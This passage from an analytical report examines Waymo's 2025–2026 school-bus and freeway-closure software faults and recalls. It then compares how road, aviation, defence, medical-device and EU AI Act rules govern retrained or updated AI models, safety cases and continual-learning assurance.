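Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions. All this comes from the company's own account, as NHTSA published it, which mentions software changes but not retraining. The new prediction method could have been a retrained network, a different kind of network or hand-written code. The remedy made waiting for the bus take priority over getting out of its way, which engineers could do with a rule or more training. The case is therefore good evidence about releasing and monitoring updates, but not about retraining in particular.

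If Waymo's account is right, comparing the old and new releases on encounters with stopped school buses could have revealed the fault before deployment. Log replay would have worked well for this, because the car in the recording stays stopped and the error appears as soon as the new version commands it to move. Testing the prediction method alone might have missed the fault, which came from how an older feature used the predictions. Waymo hasn't disclosed which of these tests it ran.

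A staged release could easily have missed this problem. Officials in Austin and Atlanta documented 25 violations that autumn, or roughly two a week across a fleet that drove about two million miles a week. If a twentieth of the cars had run the new version for two weeks, the chance that any of them committed a violation would have been about 18%.

Monitoring found the event of 22 September, but Waymo connected it to the fault only later, when engineers analysed the rise in such events. By then a news report had also alerted the regulator, NHTSA, which opened an investigation on 17 October. Its opening notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), describes a car in Atlanta that stopped and then drove round the front of a bus, close to children who were getting off. That also happened on 22 September, but the two accounts differ enough that they may describe separate events.

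Waymo decided to release a hotfix 38 days after the first known event, and the last cars received it 18 days later. Over those eight weeks, the fleet would have driven about 16 million miles. Waymo says releases from before 20 August didn't have the fault, so it could in principle have gone back to one, but it doesn't discuss this option in its filing. By the end of October, that software was at least ten weeks old and may have lacked other fixes, so we can't tell whether going back to it would have been safer.

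### The school district's objections

On 5 November, the day it began installing the hotfix, Waymo wrote to assure the Austin Independent School District that software updates were in place. In its reply of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), the district counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, five of them after that assurance. In one, a car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law.

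Some of the five violations may have involved cars still waiting for the hotfix, because the rollout took until 17 November. Others may have involved updated cars, which would mean the repair was incomplete. Waymo has not published each car's version record, which would settle this.

On 24 November, Tanya Topka, who directed NHTSA's defect investigations, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped driving at those times or planned to, and whether it would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo announced the recall on 5 December. Axios reported that the company considered its fixes sufficient and would not suspend service during school hours (*Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

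If it applied only on school days, the suspension would have covered about a quarter of the week, and only in one city. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, mentions two narrower measures Waymo could have tried. It could have put safety drivers in the cars or used online tracking apps to avoid school buses.

As part of Waymo's defence, a spokesperson said that its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). If that figure is right, it is a strong argument against taking the cars off the road altogether. But it covers all pedestrians on every kind of street, so a fleet can do well on that measure and still handle school buses badly.

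The Safety Board also considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, which is a more relevant comparison, but Waymo's filing doesn't give the figures. Koopman offers a rough estimate that Waymo's cars committed such violations perhaps ten times as often as people. A firmer estimate would need the mileage that both groups drive near school buses. He also reports that only 2% of the drivers caught by Austin's bus cameras offend again. Fined drivers can be more careful the next day, but a fleet's cars can all keep the same fault until they receive an update.

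Koopman adds that if the behaviour was new that autumn, as Waymo says, the fleet's earlier miles didn't predict how the cars would behave around school buses.

### The remote assistant's wrong answer

In December, the Austin district held a data-collection event for Waymo. Violations continued in January, and one had a different immediate cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and makes recommendations, gave a preliminary account of that violation in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

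On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. There was no collision. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car moved.

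The software had correctly stopped and sent the assistant a question, so rolling it back or improving its recognition of school buses would not obviously have fixed the problem. The NTSB has not yet determined why the assistant gave that answer. The video may have been unclear, or the assistant may have looked at the wrong vehicle or answered too quickly.

A wrong "No" sends the car past children, which is much worse than the delay to an empty car caused by a wrong "Yes". Waymo could therefore require a second person to confirm each "No", and keep the car where it is until then. As with pairs of sonar reviewers, this would help less if the same unclear video misled both people. The software could also reject a "No" while its own detector still picks up flashing lights. Waymo could test either measure by sending assistants recorded scenes with known answers.

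### Incidents after the remedy

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the school-bus incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo reported that every affected car had the fix, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The agency will also look for the causes of the later incidents, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. The total number of incidents is hidden, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post based on the agency's filing.

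The fix may have had an effect even though most of the incidents came after it, because the later period was longer. Suppose 40% of the incidents fell in the nine weeks between mid-September and 17 November, and 60% in the 27 school weeks after that. The weekly rate would have halved, and the rate per mile would have fallen further if the fleet was growing. But halving the rate at which cars pass stopped school buses would still leave a serious defect. The later incidents may also have had other causes, such as the assistant's answer in January.

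Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is some evidence of improvement, because Austin alone had counted an average of 1.5 violations a week in autumn 2025. At that rate, there would have been about 30 violations over 20 school weeks, and it would be surprising if none had led to a citation.

Citations undercount violations, because somebody has to record each violation and decide to issue a citation. The event of 22 September 2025 did not lead to one. Koopman notes that most of the reports came from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras, while those from Atlanta depended on bystanders. A company that relies on citations to monitor its software will therefore learn least in cities without cameras. Waymo could give better evidence by publishing, for each software version, how many times its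 vehicles encountered stopped school buses and how many of those encounters ended in a violation.

### Freeway construction zones

Waymo's freeway faults came back after a restriction and again after a recall. On 11 April 2026, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone, and five similar events followed on 19 April. The Field Safety Committee began meeting the next day. It restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved how it tracked and responded to closures.

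On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The committee imposed new restrictions the next day, this time until engineers had found and dealt with the causes. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which the company amended on 2 July, the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

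The Safety Board asked for more information on 1 June and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also changed its procedures to identify planned closures and let remote assistants do more for a car in a construction zone. It began installing the software on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June, so some cars may still have had the old software when freeway driving resumed. Waymo could have used its version records to keep those cars on ordinary streets, but it doesn't say whether it did.

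Rollback would probably not have helped here either, since the affected software again dated back to March 2022. Closed-course tests could have caught the May fault if engineers had combined a row of cones with another hazard, such as a car cutting in. Tests with cones alone might have missed it. For the planned closures in Phoenix, engineers would need to check whether each closure is added to the fleet's maps before the cars get there.

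### The return of the freeway fault

Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. According to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU. tras el ingreso de 11* (2026), Waymo then narrowed the conditions for freeway driving to keep its cars away from closures, but three cars drove through stretches marked off with cones on 9 November. The article reports no collisions or injuries that day.

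The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues Waymo's permits in the state, had also lost confidence in the June remedy. On 11 November it barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Its reasons included three cars entering a construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Rzeczpospolita's *Policja spowalniała ruch. Robotaksówka Waymo próbowała ominąć radiowozy* dates all three entries to 5 November, while Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* says they happened on separate occasions.

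In the other incident, on 6 November, a Waymo car tried to get past police during a traffic break, in which officers slow all the traffic behind them to clear the road ahead. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*, explains that a patrol car does this by weaving slowly across the lanes with its lights on. This situation needs a different test from a row of cones, because the lane ahead looks open and only the officer's behaviour shows that drivers must stay back.

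Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets too. On 19 November it filed recall 26E086 for the closed lanes, covering 4,488 vehicles according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). A Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, reported that the company was still working on a remedy. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* reported that Waymo continued to test on freeways with specialists at the wheel. Waymo does not appear to have announced a remedy or a return to freeways by the end of November.

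Before lifting the ban on Waymo's robotaxis using California freeways, the DMV will want evidence that the cars recognise roadworks, closures and emergency vehicles and respond correctly, according to Auto.cz's *Autonomní taxíky Waymo nesmí na kalifornské dálnice. Stahují se ze všech*.

The reason the June remedy failed to prevent the autumn incidents isn't public. The remedy may have covered only some kinds of closure, a later release may have weakened it, or the cars may have met situations that no test included. The second would be a regression, and Waymo could check for it by running the June software on the October recordings. Whatever the cause, the first entry into a closed lane after a recall for entering construction zones was a strong reason to stop and investigate. Eight such incidents happened over more than five weeks before Waymo narrowed the conditions for freeway driving.

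Many of the year's incidents happened in clusters, with five on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 9 November. If several cars drove into the same closure, Waymo could have prevented some of these incidents by blocking that stretch of road for the whole fleet as soon as the first car went in. A block like this works within minutes and doesn't require anyone to understand the fault.

The second recall of 19 November, 26E087, shows how long an ordinary update can take. On 8 May, a Waymo car stopped when an officer directing traffic signalled it to. Passing vehicles then hid the officer, and the car moved forward and collided with another vehicle. AutoSpies reports that Waymo began sending out an update in mid-September, and Reuters reports that it finished on 6 November. The rollout took about seven weeks, compared with 12 days for the school-bus hotfix, and ended almost six months after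 the crash. A simulation that briefly hid the officer could have revealed the fault if it ran long enough to show what the car did next.

### Who could stop the cars

| Who | What they can change | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Remote assistant | What one car does next | Answered "No" on 12 January |
| Field Safety Committee (Waymo) | Hotfixes, and where the fleet may drive | Ordered the school-bus hotfix; restricted freeway driving in April and May |
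| Safety Board (Waymo) | Whether to conduct a recall | Decided on the school-bus, flood and June freeway recalls |
| Austin school district | Nothing directly | Asked Waymo to stop driving at school times |
| NHTSA | Whether to investigate a defect or a remedy | Opened inquiries in October 2025 and November 2026 |
| NTSB | Nothing directly; it makes recommendations | Began an investigation in January 2026 |
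| California DMV | Waymo's permit in that state | Barred driverless freeway operation |

Waymo's filings show that it could restrict its fleet quickly, as it did on the day of the flood and on the day after the seven freeway events in May. It reported no restriction in its school-bus filing, although it knew the cause by the end of October and didn't finish updating every car until 17 November. The Field Safety Committee began analysing the comparative risk of the fault on the day it ordered the hotfix. Waymo hasn't published that analysis, so outsiders can't judge whether it justified keeping the cars on the road at school times.

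Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to take its cars off the road when it has proof that they are breaking traffic rules, and whether outsiders should take part in that decision. A published stopping rule would partly settle this. For example, after one confirmed case of a car passing a stopped school bus, the rule could keep the fleet off bus routes at school times until every car has the fix and the updated cars have encountered a set number of stopped school buses without a violation. The district would then have known in November 2025 what Waymo had to show, and Waymo would have had a reason to count those encounters from the first day.

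## What regulators require when a model changes

Waymo did not need federal approval for the software release that had its cars driving past stopped school buses, or for the hotfix that followed. US law lets a company release an update and holds the company responsible afterwards. Under other regimes, an authority may inspect the company's update process, the changed machine or a plan for future changes before release. Few of these rules mention retraining. Most treat a retrained model as a software change, with requirements that depend on what the change affects.

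| Regime | Who decides on a change | When | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal road law | The manufacturer | The regulator acts after release | The manufacturer's own tests, then reports of defects |
| California driverless permits | The state, for the conditions of the permit | Before driving starts, with power to intervene later | The company's application and its driving record |
| UN Regulation 156 | The manufacturer, or an authority if the change affects an approved system | Before release | Records of the update, and new tests if the authority asks |
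| EU AI Act | The developer, sometimes with an outside assessor | Before a substantially modified system goes into use | A new assessment against the Act |
| Civil aviation | The aviation authority, or an approved company for minor changes | Before release | Analysis and tests of the new design |
| US autonomous weapons | The Department of Defense | Before use | Repeated testing |
| US medical devices | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for a plan of changes | Before the first planned change | Test methods and pass marks |

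### US roads

US manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. Those standards cover brakes and crash protection, among other things, but don't test how well a driverless car recognises a school bus. A company can therefore replace its driving model without NHTSA's approval.

NHTSA can open an investigation if it suspects a safety defect. A manufacturer that finds a defect itself must report it within five working days and must repair the vehicles free of charge. Waymo's Safety Board decided on the flood recall on 24 April 2026, and the company's report is dated 1 May, the fifth working day.

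The recall system is designed for cars that customers own. The manufacturer writes to the owners, they take their cars to a dealer, and the manufacturer reports how many it has repaired. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter acknowledging the flood recall, sets much the same requirements for Waymo. The company must submit a draft of its owner letter at least five days before mailing it, then file eight quarterly progress reports and three annual ones. But Waymo runs the fleet, and all 3,791 vehicles had its interim update by 20 April, 11 days before the date of the report.

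Progress reports, which track the share of cars updated, are useful when owners ignore the manufacturer's letter. In a robotaxi fleet, that share can reach 100% within days or weeks, even if the update doesn't work.

Even when a company files a recall after sending the fix, the filing puts the fault on public record and commits the company to a remedy that NHTSA can examine. In the flood case, Waymo had only restricted where its cars drove, so the agency required an amended report describing the final remedy. NHTSA can also investigate whether a remedy has worked, as it began to do for the school-bus recall in November 2026.

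NHTSA's acknowledgement letter of 17 June, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), does not approve the new software. It lists the remedy as still under development, although Waymo had begun installing it on 16 June. In it, the agency sets no test for the software and doesn't ask Waymo to wait for a decision.

At the state level, California's permits limit where and under what conditions a company's driverless cars may operate. The company needs the state's approval to widen those limits, but a retrained model that drives within them doesn't automatically require that approval. The state can also restrict a permit without waiting for a federal recall, as it did with Waymo's freeway driving.

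### Updates to approved vehicles

In the EU, Japan and many other places, a new car model needs type approval. An authority checks a representative vehicle, and the approval covers all vehicles of that type. Under a 1958 UN agreement, participating countries recognise one another's approvals. Software updates complicate this arrangement because they can change how a car behaves after its type has been approved.

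*Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a guide from the UK's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, explains that UN Regulation 155 covers cybersecurity and UN Regulation 156 covers software updates. The EU has made Regulation 156 part of its type approval for whole vehicles because, according to the legal text on EUR-Lex, an update may affect other approved systems in the same vehicle.

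Under Regulation 156, an authority first assesses the manufacturer's system for managing updates. Its certificate lasts up to three years, and the authority can check the system at any time and withdraw the certificate. The 2021 text, reproduced in Glama's *UN Regulation No. 156*, then requires several steps for each update:

1. The manufacturer identifies the vehicles that will receive the update and checks that it is compatible with their hardware and software.
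2. It assesses whether the update affects an approved system, adds or changes a function, or makes earlier test results out of date.
3. If the change affects an approval, the manufacturer notifies the authority, which can accept that the vehicle still complies or require another test report.
4. The manufacturer records the purpose of the update, the systems it may affect, whether it sought approval, and confirmation that the update passed its tests.
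5. It gives the user information about the update, and installs it only when the vehicle is in a safe state and has enough power.

The clause behind the third step concerns the approved update arrangements themselves. UN regulations on particular systems, such as brakes, contain similar clauses.

Suppose a carmaker retrains the pedestrian detector in its emergency-braking system. The hardware and the function stay the same, but the earlier braking tests used the old model parameters. The only convincing way for the engineers to find out whether those results still apply is to repeat at least some of the tests.

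The manufacturer first decides whether an update affects the approval. If it decides that the update doesn't, the authority may not see the new model until it audits the records. Under Regulation 156, the software behind each approval has an identification number, which the manufacturer has to change if an update leads to a new or extended approval. Otherwise the number can stay the same, even if retraining has changed every parameter in the model. The manufacturer's register still has to list the new software version and the data for checking its integrity, such as a hash, so an auditor can find the change.

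Regulation 156 requires the manufacturer to confirm that an update has passed "verification and validation procedures", but it sets no minimum detection rate and no limit on regressions. A manufacturer could comply with a thorough comparison of the old and new versions or with a much weaker test that the authority has accepted.

Its rollback rule also covers only failed or interrupted wireless updates, after which the vehicle must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state. The rule doesn't apply when a model installs correctly but then drives unsafely, for example by passing a stopped school bus.

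A UN document on AI in vehicle safety systems addresses retraining more directly. According to the summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, these systems do not learn in the field. Retraining produces a new system version, which engineers must verify and validate again. The new version also needs a new assessment and a controlled update under Regulation 156.

Officials are still working out how to apply type approval to cars already on the road. In April 2026, France proposed letting manufacturers seek separate approvals for the software in new vehicles and in registered ones without duplicating tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Germany raised a different problem after one authority certified a manufacturer's update system and another approved its vehicle. It argued that this split made assessment and enforcement harder, and proposed that a single authority handle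 both the certification and the approval. In a paper it submitted, the UK warned of large consequences for manufacturers that work with several authorities, and suggested that the authorities share more information instead.

### New UN rules for automated driving

In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The forum approved two texts because countries have different legal systems. Both contain the same technical requirements, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a post by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT. Countries can write the first, the Global Technical Regulation, into their own law and keep self-certification. The second, UN Regulation 185, uses type approval that participating countries recognise.

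Regulation 185 was not yet in force in November 2026. The United Nations (2026) sent it to the participating countries on 30 July. It takes effect after six months, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of those countries object.

The draft approved in January required an automated driving system to be free from unreasonable risk and to drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. It also required manufacturers to run a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the vehicle's life.

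A central document is the safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing, defines it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough for the market. The rules set no single performance score that every vehicle has to reach. This lets an authority take account of a system's operating domain, but it also makes approval depend on how well the authority can judge a complicated argument. The details are still changing. In October 2026, GlobalAutoRegs listed candidate amendments to both texts, and work on how to test whether a safety case is suitable.

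*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out the EU's own approval procedure for fully automated vehicles. The current consolidated version dates from March 2026.

China controls individual updates more directly. A notice that two government agencies issued in February 2025 requires carmakers to file wireless updates with the authorities before sending them out. Updates that involve automated driving functions may need government approval, and manufacturers must treat an update that removes a safety defect as a recall. A separate national standard, GB 44496-2024, sets technical requirements for vehicle software updates.

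### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to their risk. Developers of "high-risk" systems have to assess them against requirements on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight before putting them on the market. They have to repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification".

Under the Act, a change is a substantial modification if the developer did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose. Retraining a model therefore doesn't always count as a substantial modification.

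For systems that continue to learn after they enter the market, the Act doesn't count changes as substantial if the developer determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Suppose the maker of a warehouse robot documents that it will retrain the robot's person detector every three months on new recordings, and gives the tests and pass marks for each version. An update that follows this plan would probably not count as substantial. If the maker then uses the same model to let the robot work around children, it has changed the intended purpose and needs a new assessment.

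The definition is open to interpretation. A plan to "retrain the model as needed" would cover almost every future update but give an assessor nothing to check. A useful plan would limit which data, model architectures and operating conditions can change.

Most of the Act's requirements don't apply directly to cars and aircraft that have their own EU approval systems, but the EU is supposed to take those requirements into account when it writes new rules for these vehicles. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, such as a navy's mine detector. The 2024 text covered robots mainly when AI served as a safety component in machinery that needed an outside assessment. The EU amended the Act in 2026, so a robot maker would have to check the amended text to see whether these duties still apply to its machine, and from what date.

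### Aviation and weapons

Aviation authorities approve aircraft designs before they enter service, and major changes need approval too. Companies with the right authorisation can often approve minor changes themselves. Retraining a model that helps a pilot find a runway would probably count as a major change, because an error could make a landing unsafe.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes "learned" AI (a frozen model) from "learning" AI, which continues to change in operation. The FAA can assess a learned model, and each retrained version of it, with methods similar to those for other software. Assessing a learning model would require some way to show that it will remain safe after changes that nobody has seen yet.

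The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) 2024 guidance on machine learning similarly covers only models that developers train offline and freeze before approval. EASA published a formal proposal on AI in aviation in November 2025. For now, a retraining loop fits aviation rules best if each new version is a separate, fixed model with its own evidence.

The 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires an autonomous weapon system to go through testing and evaluation again if the way it operates changes, for example through machine learning. This is to check that the system has kept its safety features and still works as intended, so testers have to look for regressions as well as test the improvement.

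The directive covers weapon systems, so it probably does not apply to unarmed underwater vehicles that only mark possible mines, like those Project AMMO serves. Military officials still have to decide whether to accept a retrained detector, but under other testing and procurement rules.

### Updating a safety case

When a developer updates a model that has a safety case, it has to find out which parts of the case the new version has weakened. The sonar team, for example, would have to do this if it had written a safety case for version 1 and wanted to release version 2.

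| Claim in the safety case | Is the evidence from version 1 still enough? |
|---|---|
| The vehicle surfaces if the detector crashes | Probably, if nobody has changed the software around the detector |
| The detector finds at least 90% of mines on flat sand | No, the team has to repeat the test with the new θ |
| At least 95% of the training labels are correct | Only for the old recordings, so the team has to sample the new labels |
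| Operators notice when the detector is wrong | Doubtful, because version 2 makes different mistakes |

The team can keep the first argument but has to renew the others, at least in part. This takes less work than writing a new safety case, but somebody has to trace how each claim depends on the model. If the team overlooks the claim about operators, the safety case will look complete but still include evidence about a detector that is no longer in use.

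UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, calls for developers to keep the safety case up to date throughout the product's life and to assess how changes affect it. It also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements that can show whether a claim is no longer true in service. For the claim about flat sand, one indicator could be the share of dummy mines found on each mission. The developer proposes and defends the rate a mine detector has to reach, since the standard doesn't set one, and an assessor can challenge the argument.

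ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles, with particular attention to data. Abbaspour and colleagues base their framework on it and treat datasets, like code, as safety-critical products. They link each safety requirement to measurable properties of the dataset and to evidence that the dataset has them. If a developer claims in a safety case that a car can detect pedestrians at night, they should be able to trace that claim to the night images and their labels. After retraining, they can use the same links to find which claims depend on recordings that have been added or removed.

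Waymo has described a similar process for revising its safety case. According to Ullrich and colleagues, the company checks from the top down whether the acceptance criteria are reasonable and sufficient for the overall claim, and from the bottom up whether the evidence is sound and represents the conditions in which the cars will drive. An update can fail the first check if a criterion leaves out school buses, even when the evidence for that criterion is excellent. It can fail the second if a simulation result is accurate but covers roads the cars won't use.

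Neither standard by itself gives a regulator power over a release. A law, a contract or a regulator has to require compliance, and an assessor needs access to the evidence behind the claims.

### Approving the procedure in advance

US medical-device law offers a precedent for approving a series of updates together. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" to the FDA when it applies to sell a device. The plan describes the intended changes, the risks they could bring, and how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model and test it. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can release updates that follow it without a new application for each one. Changes outside the plan go through the normal process.

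For the sonar detector, a plan could allow retraining on images from new types of seabed while keeping the same sonar and model architecture. Before each release, the team would test the new version on the same 400 mines on flat sand and 200 on ripples, and on a fixed set of false-alarm tests. The new version would have to find at least 92% of the mines on sand and miss no kind of mine more often than the version in use. A person outside the team would hold the test images. If the navy wanted to use a different sonar, the team would have to seek approval again.

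Under such a plan, the developer makes most of the case for future updates at the start. The approver must be convinced that the tests would catch a bad version, because later versions may be released without anyone outside the developer examining them. If the tests omit half-buried mines, the plan authorises every future update without testing it on them. Repeated use also makes the test set less reliable, so the plan needs a way to replace it.

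In *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (2023), Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues proposed automating much of this procedure. They work at a US Navy aviation centre and wanted to use their system with cameras that track activity on aircraft carrier decks.

Their design keeps two sets of parameters for each image classifier. An active set learns from new data, while a reserve set changes only when the software accepts an update. The software accepts new parameters only if they meet the performance requirements and the current ones do not. Engineers can instead let it accept new parameters whenever they perform better than the current ones. A human supervisor also has to approve the replacement, unless engineers have switched off that step.

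Other parts of the design compare new images with the training data and check the classifier against a test set to detect forgetting. The system can alert people, start retraining or shut itself down. Live images have no labels, so the system relies on "trust scores", such as the entropy of the classifier's outputs, which can miss mistakes the classifier makes with high confidence.

The most unusual part is a "certifier", which would use simulated future data to estimate how long the system will keep meeting its requirements and when it is likely to fail. The certificate would expire, and the system would then need another inspection. This would suit a machine whose surroundings change steadily, but the estimate depends on the simulation including the change that causes the failure.

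Goodman and colleagues experimented with small pictures of handwritten digits in place of carrier decks. They trained a classifier on digits rotated by up to 10 degrees. It scored 100% on digits rotated by 10 to 20 degrees and 22% on those rotated by 90 to 120 degrees. They then tested whether retraining could maintain accuracy as the digits rotated further. Retraining made no significant difference in one set of trials, but in another, retraining with fast replacement of old data kept accuracy higher. They attribute the different results to how quickly the data changed, but the rotation steps they give for the two sets overlap, and each result is an average of only three runs.

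These results support only the claim that monitoring and retraining can sometimes extend the range in which a simple classifier works. Goodman and colleagues left the prediction and certification parts to future experiments, so they offer an early design for certifying a system that changes, but no evidence that a regulator could rely on such a certificate.

### The cost of waiting

Prior approval can stop a weak update, but it can also leave a known fault on the road. A simple comparison shows when each danger is greater. Let r be the number of violations a week that the current fault causes, and d the length of the review in weeks. Let q be the chance that the update is harmful, c the chance that the review catches it, and h the extra violations a harmful update would cause before the company withdrew it. Waiting prevents more violations than it allows if

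q × c × h > r × d

Suppose the fault causes two violations a week and the review takes four weeks, so waiting allows eight more violations. The update has a 10% chance of being harmful, in which case it would cause 40 violations. If the review catches half of harmful updates, it prevents two violations on average. In this example, the company should send the fix immediately, because waiting allows more violations than the review prevents.

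The answer changes if the cars stop driving in the affected conditions. Keeping them away from school buses during the review would bring r close to zero, and almost any chance of catching a bad fix would then justify the wait on safety grounds, though there would be fewer journeys and less income. Similar reasoning applies to an update that adds a new manoeuvre, because no dangerous fault persists while the authority examines the update.

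These numbers are hard to know in practice. The developer usually knows them better than the regulator does, but it also has an interest in resuming service. If the developer alone estimates q, a weak fix can be released because the people who missed the first fault think the second version is sound. An outside reviewer helps only if they have enough data and expertise to find something the developer missed. A reviewer who reads the developer's summary and runs no tests may have a low c and still take four weeks.

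Regulators could let a company restrict its fleet and install a safety repair at once, but require outside approval before it lifts the restriction. California's freeway ban has this effect, because the state now decides when Waymo's driverless cars can return.
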